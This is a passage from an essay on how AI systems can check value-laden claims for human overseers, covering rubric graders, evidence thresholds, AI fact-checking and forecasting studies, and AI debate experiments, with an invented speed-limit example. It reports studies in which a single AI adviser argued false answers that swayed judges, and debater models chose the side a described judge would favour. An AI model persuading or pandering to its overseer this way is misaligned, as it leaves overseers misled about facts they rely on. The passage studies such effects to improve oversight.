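Alexandrova's rules work fairly well on the mixed claim "30 km/h roads are safe". An AI system can state the two traffic engineers' standards (fewer deaths than on similar roads, and a child being able to cross alone) and check the roads against each. If the roads meet both, the overseer can accept the claim without choosing between the engineers. If they meet only the first, the system should report that result without using the word "safe".

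Even then, the claim contains some value judgment. Children can be hurt crossing even the quietest road, so the second engineer's standard needs a number, such as one injury in ten million crossings. A traffic study can check whether a road meets that standard, but it cannot show that the number is the right one.

"The answer was harmful" is harder to handle. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" is both *ambiguous*, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and *vague*, because the limits of each are unclear. A developer can remove the ambiguity by naming one kind of harm, such as emotional harm, but the term is still vague because somebody must decide how much emotional harm makes an answer harmful.

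Putnam's example of the surgeons also applies to "harmful". If the word meant "left the user distressed", an honest but very upsetting answer about a medical diagnosis would be harmful, while a flattering answer that encouraged a ruinous investment would not be, at least until the user lost the money. An AI system could check narrower claims, such as whether an answer gave a dangerous dose of a drug. For many other answers, the overseer would have to decide which of the user's interests matter before anyone could judge whether the answer had damaged them.

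### When an AI grader settles the meaning

Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers against a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria. If a criterion contains a contested word, the grader has to interpret it to give a score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what it should mean. They add that a model must often pick a meaning to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only when it causes further harm.

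Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. A grading model checks for problems such as one-sided coverage and assigns a bias score. It must interpret phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics understand differently. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which interpretation produced it. The researchers call this *normative smuggling*, because the model's standard replaces the user's while the result looks neutral.

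Comparing several graders can expose the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of separately trained models applied rules that Anthropic had written for its own models. When the rule concerned "humanity's benefit", the graders disagreed in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treated such disagreement as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects reasonable differences over what benefits humanity. They argue that unanimity might be more worrying, because it would make it seem that only one reading exists.

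Graders might also disagree because some of them reasoned badly, so the disagreement alone does not show who is right. A developer could find the cause by asking each grader to state the definition it used. If two graders used the same definition but gave different scores, at least one may have made a mistake, or the case may be borderline. If their definitions differed, someone has to choose which one to use.

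Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a safeguard from content moderation in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy. This would catch many borderline cases, but it would not detect a model that reads "harmful" in the same narrow way however the policy is phrased. They also suggest that interfaces show several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each.

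Defining a term precisely can break an agreement that depends on its vagueness. Diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague so that governments with different aims can all sign it. Similarly, councillors might agree to make the roads "safe" and then disagree when an AI system asks them to choose a maximum number of injuries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count the loss of such agreements among the risks of fixing a term's meaning. An overseer who must approve or reject a particular speed limit has less room for vagueness, because the decision will favour one standard even if nobody names it.

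### How strong the evidence must be

Even when nobody disputes a claim's wording, deciding that the evidence is strong enough to accept it can involve a value judgment. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong in such a decision *inductive risk*. Better evidence reduces this risk, but not the problem with "safe". Alexandrova notes that a mixed claim would stay value-laden even if values played no part in deciding how much evidence to require.

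The classic argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Others had pointed out that scientists choose their problems according to their values and have personal biases. Rudner found this unconvincing, because a critic could reply that such influences lie outside scientific method. He therefore looked for a value judgment inside it:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
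2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked how sure they needed to be.

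Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, defends the fourth premise against the objection that science has its own standards of evidence, such as precise predictions and simple explanations. Douglas replies that these standards help people judge how strong the evidence is, but not whether it is strong enough to act on. Scientists also can't avoid the problem by waiting, because saying nothing about a real danger can do harm too.

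A simple formula makes the fourth premise precise. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is better when the first cost is lower, which means when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

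The formula follows from the rule that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value. Jeffrey (1956) called this rule the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

Suppose the claim is that few drivers would avoid the new speed limit by using side streets. If the city accepts the claim and it is false, people will die in the side streets. If the city rejects it and it is true, the new limit will be delayed, and people will die on the main roads in the meantime. An overseer who considers the first error nine times as bad as the second should require a probability above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 before accepting the claim. An overseer who considers the errors equally bad should require only a probability above 0.5. If both correctly judge from the evidence that the claim is 80% likely, the first should reject it and the second should accept it.

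Institutions set different thresholds for the same reason. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas observes that emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, to avoid missing anyone who is. Courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. An AI checker that labels a claim "true" whenever it is more likely than not uses a threshold of 0.5, which treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad, though its developer may have thought of the threshold as a technical setting.

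### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey accepted that choosing a threshold requires values and concluded that scientists should not choose one. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a pet monkey. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will serve one of them badly. Choosing the strictest threshold would not help, because it would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give them both the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

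This suits an AI checker well, since it may serve thousands of overseers with different values and can give a probability for every subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, one of the two AI systems already estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

Returning to the invented speed-limit figures shows how much this can matter. The lower limit adds 2 million hours of travel and prevents 10 deaths on the main roads, but if drivers divert, 3 people will die in the side streets. The overseer accepts up to 250,000 hours per death prevented. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that few drivers will divert, and the checker uses a threshold of 0.9:

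| What the checker reports | Deaths the overseer expects to prevent | Hours per death prevented | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| "Not established", which the overseer treats as false | 7 | 286,000 | Reject |
| "80% likely" | 9.4 | 213,000 | Approve |

The 9.4 is the average of 10 and 7, weighted by their probabilities. An overseer who saw only the first report would reject a policy that their own values favour, because the checker was more cautious on their behalf than they would have been.

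Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so has made another value judgment about whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough.

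Douglas endorses this objection and writes that, to her knowledge, none of Rudner's critics had addressed it. Jeffrey did address it briefly. He replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he conceded that the objection was serious and might be fatal to his view.

The objection is less serious for an AI checker than it sounds, because a developer can test whether about 80% of the claims the checker rates as 80% likely turn out to be true. The stakes still affect how closely the figures must match before anyone relies on them, but an overseer who can see the test results can make that judgment. The objection is more serious when nobody can run such a test, as with a one-off forecast about a new technology.

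Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who advise policymakers must make value judgments for practical reasons. One such reason could be the format they have to report in. If an AI system must describe its findings as "likely" or "unlikely", it has to round its probabilities and, in borderline cases, decide which way to err.

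### Value choices in classifying evidence

A deeper problem for Jeffrey is that scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends Hempel's idea to choices of method, to the classification of data and to the interpretation of results. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers gave rats daily doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study, and pathologists examined the slides of the female rats' livers twice more, once in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once in 1990 for the paper industry. Douglas compares the number of rats they judged to have tumours:

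| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody repeated the experiment, so all the differences come from how people classified the same slides. In 1990 seven pathologists used a new classification system meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation of dioxins.

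Counting every borderline growth as a tumour will make dioxins look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting none will make them look less dangerous, which may put the public at risk. Douglas concludes that pathologists have to consider which error would be worse. Hiding the doses from them would not fully solve the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in the two higher-dose groups, where the dioxins also caused visible liver damage.

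The example shows that a probability calculated from one of these counts depends on how somebody handled the borderline slides, and that the person who receives the probability cannot see this. It does not show that values influenced any of the three counts. The change in the classification system may explain much of the drop in 1990. The choice of count also did not affect every conclusion. On all three counts, the rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than the untreated rats, and those on the lowest dose did not.

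An AI checker would face the same problem in the speed-limit case with the subclaim that looks most plainly factual, "how many people die on these roads each year". Suppose police records list 20 deaths a year on the main roads, but 6 are borderline. For example, one driver may have had a heart attack before crashing, and one pedestrian may have died of complications months later. If slower traffic halves the deaths and the checker counts all 20, the policy prevents 10 deaths at 200,000 hours each. If the checker leaves out the borderline cases, the policy prevents 7 at 286,000 hours each, and the overseer, whose maximum is 250,000, rejects it.

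A checker could extend Jeffrey's approach to cover this by giving each borderline death or slide its own probability and carrying the uncertainty through to the result. Douglas thinks it unreasonable to expect scientists to do this in every case. Her example is studies that rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how unreliable. An AI system could easily do the extra calculations, which answers part of her objection. It could not calculate an error rate that nobody has measured, but it could show the overseer how the verdict changes under different assumptions.

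Douglas limits her argument in two ways. First, values matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when an error would have no effect outside research, as with some work on beams of atoms. Second, researchers may use values only to help decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, so wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

### Should the checker consider the consequences?

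In *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2011) argues that Douglas's position still invites scientists to fit the evidence to a policy. He discusses a hypothetical case from her 2009 book, in which a pollutant is correlated with deaths from respiratory failure but nobody has shown that it causes them. If controlling the pollutant is cheap, Douglas thinks a scientist may responsibly say that the evidence sufficiently supports a causal link. Pielke objects that this reverses the idea of precaution, which is to act even though the evidence is weak. Douglas's scientist would instead describe the evidence as sufficient because the action is worth taking. Pielke also asks what the scientist should say if controls are expensive and some groups would gain while others lose.

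Pielke proposes that policymakers ask narrower questions, such as what researchers know about the health effects at various concentrations, or what each possible regulation would achieve. Scientists would answer and state the uncertainty. They could still recommend a policy on weak evidence, as long as they made clear that they were doing so. He calls this "value-transparent science".

When an AI checker reports to an overseer, Pielke has the better argument about the final verdict on a claim. Suppose the checker is 60% sure that drivers will obey the new limit, but reports the claim as true because new signs are cheap. The overseer then treats compliance as certain and also counts the low cost of the signs in favour of the policy, so the cost influences the decision twice and the overseer has no way to notice.

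Douglas's position is stronger when people will act on a claim directly. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she compares an expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. The people inside will not ask for a probability, so the person deciding has to weigh the danger of a false alarm against the danger of waiting. An assistant answering a worried user's question about a possible poisoning is in a similar position.

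Pielke's proposal also leaves in place the choices that Douglas found in the dioxin slides. A policymaker could hardly ask a narrower question than "How many rats had tumours?", yet three groups of experts gave three different answers. Philosophers still dispute how widely the argument applies. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that the critic Brian MacGillivray has refuted some versions of it, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. An AI checker can at least show such trade-offs by reporting that 14 deaths are clear and 6 are borderline, and explaining why those 6 were hard to classify.

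## Checking the factual parts

Once an overseer has listed the subquestions, clarified their wording and decided how much certainty to demand, the AI system still has to answer them correctly, and the overseer has to believe the answers. Some premises are much easier to get right than others. An AI system may be able to look up a current fact in a record, but it can't do that for forecasts or causal beliefs, which lay behind most of the root disagreements in the podcast arguments about AI.

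### Recorded facts

People check recorded facts well but slowly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims made by language models. When two more annotators rechecked 50 of these claims, both agreed with the original label 94% of the time. Each claim took about nine minutes of work and cost $7.50 to check. At that rate, checking separate travel-time estimates for 400 junctions would cost $3,000.

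The claims came from eleven models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, for example, one model wrongly claimed that it normally costs money. For each claim, the annotators read up to ten web pages from approved sources and decided whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or did neither. Niwa and colleagues then gave six models the same task. When given the text of a source page, GPT-5.1 chose the right label for 74.1% of claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 74.6%.

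All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details. Sonnet 5 judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the details. GPT-5.1 showed a smaller gap, 71% against 75%, which could be due to chance. Because details outnumber direct answers, an overall accuracy score can overstate how well a checker handles the direct answers, which an overseer's verdict usually depends on.

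The four smaller models also labelled many more claims as supported when given the context. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, the date and the relevant passage. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer, the figure rose to 93%, even though the instructions were to judge the claim alone. The results for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed far less. This suggests giving a weak checker one subclaim at a time, but a checker that never receives two subclaims together cannot detect that "safe" means something different in each.

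These accuracy figures probably understate what AI can do now. The models had to return a label without explaining it and could not search for more evidence, and stronger models have appeared since. Better models would still leave gaps, because the annotators found too little evidence to decide 29% of the claims. A wider search might settle some of these, since the annotators used a fixed set of pages that excluded PDF documents. For the rest, a checker that always answered "true" or "false" would be guessing.

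### Claims labelled "Unevaluable"

The annotators labelled another 175 claims, or 9.1%, "Unevaluable", meaning that no evidence could settle them even in principle. Some were value statements, such as "The government should be more transparent." Others used a relative word without a standard, such as the claim that Japan's government allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students. The label also covered hypothetical statements and a model's remarks about itself, such as that it could not discuss a particular incident, so the 9.1% includes more than value judgments.

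The figure is probably too low for mixed claims. A language model had rewritten the claims to be concrete and verifiable before the annotators saw them. Niwa and colleagues also normally kept the "Unevaluable" label only when all three annotators chose it. If one annotator thought a claim expressed a value judgment and the other two found a page that supported it, the claim counted as supported. Mixed claims are the most likely to divide annotators this way.

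The guidelines also treat some value judgments as checkable. Niwa and colleagues say the claim about a large scholarship budget becomes checkable if it states the sum of 22.2 billion yen. Government records can confirm the sum, but not that it is large. Similarly, a checker might label "These roads are dangerous, with 20 deaths a year" as supported after confirming only the number. Separate entries for the deaths and the word "dangerous" would serve an overseer better.

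Niwa and colleagues left all 175 claims out when they tested the models. The results therefore show only how well models check claims that people have already sorted as factual. An AI system that splits questions for an overseer would first have to do that sorting itself, which the study did not test.

### Forecasts

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ongoing test. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits questions into subquestions, searches for current information on them and combines forecasts from several models.

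The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures constantly improving systems against a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the institute also lists this limitation.

Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received, and that none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price. That strategy wouldn't help a city predict how many of its drivers will slow down, because nobody runs a betting market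 on that question.

Comparing AI systems with humans who compete in the same season avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

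Some sceptics of AI forecasting have changed their minds. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, de Neufville thought they had come close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

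For an ordinary forecast, an overseer will rarely find a better source than a good AI system. But a strong record does not show that any particular forecast is right, and asking several models adds less assurance than it seems to. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models from different companies forecast all 104 World Cup matches. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none forecast more accurately than the betting market. Much of this agreement may be because many matches had obvious favourites. Still, an overseer should not treat agreement among four models as four independent confirmations.

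Forecasts about AI itself have been much worse. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, and AI then did so. The podcast debate about extinction depended partly on such forecasts, and good results on elections and prices do not show that AI could settle them.

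### Causal claims

Advice about a policy usually depends on a *conditional forecast*, an estimate of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. For example, "How many people will die on the main roads next year if the city lowers the speed limit?" is a conditional question, and without the "if" clause it would be an ordinary one. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

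Even an accurate conditional forecast may give the wrong answer about causes. In Alexander's example, if the opposition tends to win elections when the economy is already bad, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing one.

In the invented speed limit example, this could change the verdict. Suppose councils that lower speed limits also tend to build pedestrian crossings, while councils that keep the old limit build none. A forecaster might correctly predict 10 deaths a year if the city lowers the limit and 20 if it does not. But the crossings alone would reduce deaths from 20 to 16, so if the council will build them anyway, the lower limit prevents 6 deaths a year rather than 10. An overseer who accepts at most 250,000 hours per death prevented would therefore reject the lower limit, even though both forecasts were accurate.

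One remedy is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on somebody listing the right conditions, because if nobody thinks of the crossings, all 1,024 forecasts will contain the same mistake.

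Causal forecasts are difficult to test because no one can observe the same city both with and without a lower speed limit. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the difference. This should show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, at least inside a game.

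For some causal claims, an AI system can rely on published experiments. A checker can confirm that a study found fewer deaths in other cities after they lowered their limits. But the claim that the same would happen here is a further causal claim, and the checker can't look up the answer in any record. There is therefore the least evidence of AI's reliability on causal beliefs, which were the most common source of disagreement in two of the three podcast debates.

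### Debates before judges with strong views

A correct answer doesn't help an overseer who refuses to believe it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge facts on a subject that divides them. They screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views.

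The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Before each session, a judge said whether the claim was true or false and how confident they were. The session was then either a debate or a consultancy. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

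| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Gap between methods afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 points are the gap between the two methods for mainstream judges, although the paper's abstract presents them as an improvement. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points, and about half of the gap arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. Sceptics gained almost the same amount from debate, 7.0 points, and their 4.7-point gap between the methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

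This is encouraging, but it is a weaker test of strong prior views than the recruitment suggests. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had little effect on how well they judged these specific claims. Confidence in a particular answer is a better predictor of whether a judge will resist changing it. After a debate, 61.5% of judges who started with a wrong answer and low confidence switched to the right one, compared with only a third of those who started wrong and were at least 70% confident.

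The sessions with one adviser show the opposite danger. When the adviser argued for a false answer to mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, only 39.5% of them kept the right answer. Sceptical judges in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time. Many overseers will evidently accept a confident argument from an AI system whether or not it is true. Debate protected mainstream judges considerably. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

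Presentation can also affect a debate's outcome. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Brown University in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Presentation style shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each given the background and COVID-19 views of a real participant. These model judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges, but they gave the same verdict as the person they were modeled on only about two thirds of the time. A model that disagrees with its person on a factual question may be correcting a mistake, but if the question were how many hours of delay to accept for each death prevented, it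 would be replacing the overseer's value with another.

### Research that increases misplaced confidence

An adviser that is wrong half the time makes debate look good by comparison. Most AI systems that people consult are right more often than that, which makes their errors harder to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this more realistic case. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The participants went through four steps:

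1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final judgment.

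GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who received its research questions ended with 73% accuracy, and those who didn't ended with 74%, a difference that chance could explain. On average, both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

After their 20 minutes of online research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some deference was reasonable, since participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and they ended up less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But their task was to find the wrong answers, and the research helped little with that.

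GPT-4's research questions are a small test of splitting, because an AI system chose subquestions to help a person check its own answer. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority. An overseer could therefore spend the whole 20 minutes confirming true but unhelpful subclaims. For example, somebody checking an estimate of travel delays might confirm the number of junctions and the length of each road without asking about missed bus connections.

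An earlier experiment by the same researchers tested a brief form of debate. People who questioned GPT-3.5 freely before answering were 69% accurate, below the model's own 75%. People who also read one argument from the model for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues caution that these methods were simple and that longer debates or expert judges might do better. They also knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges beat simple consultation with a leading model that chose its own answer. Any proposed method for checking subclaims should have to beat that baseline, because an overseer who only matches the AI system's accuracy adds nothing to the factual part of the judgment.

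### Disputes without an answer key

All these accuracy figures depend on an answer key. The answers came from scientific papers for the COVID-19 claims and from experts for law, surgery and Lojban. Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. Nobody has an answer key for how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a death, so a 6.9-point gain in accuracy on COVID-19 claims does not show that debate would improve an overseer's judgment of that trade-off.

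*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions of this sort. The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find each model's own view, they asked every question five times and then reworded it. They dropped 155 questions because at least one of the four models gave inconsistent answers after the rewording. The models then debated the remaining 145, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

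Carro and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured the judge's consistency instead of its accuracy. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. The researchers conclude that its prior views probably had a large influence on the outcome. That is plausible, but some of the dilemmas had an answer that most people would accept, and a good judge should choose that answer consistently. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models, which differences in values cannot explain.

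The debaters also adapted to the judge. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often chose the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they received no description. This matters for debate as Irving and colleagues designed it, because their rules let both debaters propose the same answer. If both systems know that an overseer dislikes delays, both may recommend keeping the 50 km/h limit, and the overseer would not hear the case for lowering it.

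Model judges may also misjudge what would persuade the people they stand in for. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared eight models with users of ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Each model played the poster, read the replies separately, and decided whether each would change its view.

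The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the people.

The researchers found that the models agreed with human judgment about equally poorly on propositions of fact, value and policy. This does not mean that the models were equally bad at finding the truth about all three, because the forum's records show who was persuaded, not who was right. If a model rejected a false argument that had fooled the poster, the comparison would count this as an error. The models also had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using a model to predict how a particular overseer would respond to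 an argument, and it applies to factual arguments as much as to moral ones.

Researchers could learn more about values from debates than these studies do. Suppose an overseer rejects the lower speed limit before a debate and approves it afterwards. To find out what changed, researchers could ask the overseer, before and after the debate, to estimate the deaths prevented and hours lost, and to state the most hours worth losing to prevent one death. Better evidence might have raised the estimate of deaths prevented from 7 to 10, and later records could show whether the new estimate was more accurate. Alternatively, the estimates might have stayed the same while the maximum rose from 250,000 hours to 350,000. The researchers could then repeat the debate before similar overseers with the speaking order reversed. If the maximum rose only when the limit's supporter spoke last, the order would be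 a likely cause. If it rose either way, the arguments themselves may have persuaded the overseers, but no record could show which maximum was right.

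## Putting the answers back together

Once an AI system has answered the factual subquestions, somebody has to turn the answers into a verdict. In the speed-limit example, one division was enough because only deaths and hours counted. Most decisions involve more factors, and the usual way to combine them is a *weighted sum*. This means rating each option on every factor, multiplying each rating by that factor's weight, and adding the results.

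### The weighted sum

If option *a* has ratings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ on *n* factors, its score is

*S*(*a*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*a*)

and the option with the highest score wins. The ratings are factual and the weights are evaluative, so the AI system and the overseer seem to have separate jobs. For an overseer who accepts up to 250,000 hours of delay per death prevented, the 30 km/h limit scores 10 × 250,000 − 2,000,000 = 500,000. The 40 km/h limit, which prevents 7 deaths and adds 0.8 million hours, scores 950,000 and wins.

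The jobs are harder to separate when it isn't obvious how to trade off factors such as noise or fairness against the others. A common solution is to give the worst option on each factor 0 points and the best 100, and weight the factors equally. The table applies this to the speed limit, first with three options and then with a 20 km/h limit added. All the figures are invented.

| Limit | Deaths prevented | Hours added (millions) | Average score, three options | Average score, four options |
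|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 km/h | 11 | 5.0 | – | 50.0 |
| 30 km/h | 10 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 75.5 |
| 40 km/h | 7 | 0.8 | 65.0 | 73.8 |
| 50 km/h | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Adding a 20 km/h limit that nobody wants changes the winner from 40 km/h to 30 km/h. With three options, 100 points stand for 10 deaths on one scale and 2 million hours on the other, so equal weights make one prevented death equivalent to 200,000 hours. With four options, 100 points stand for 11 deaths and 5 million hours, so the same weights make it equivalent to about 455,000 hours. Nobody chose these figures, which depend on the range each scale covers, so an overseer can't say how important safety is compared with time without knowing those ranges.

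### The Denver police bullets

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to settle a public dispute this way. In 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they said did too little to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, saying that it flattened on impact and so would penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

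Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who studied judgment, and his colleague Leonard Adelman noticed that everyone was arguing about particular bullets. This mixed up what a bullet should do with what each bullet actually does. Policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts as poor policymakers. Hammond and Adelman, who published their study in *Science* in 1976, divided the work differently:

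1. They found out from policymakers which dimensions mattered: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each dimension.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave the dimensions equal weights and combined them with the experts' ratings.

The calculation pointed to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one, was less likely to injure them seriously and was less dangerous to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

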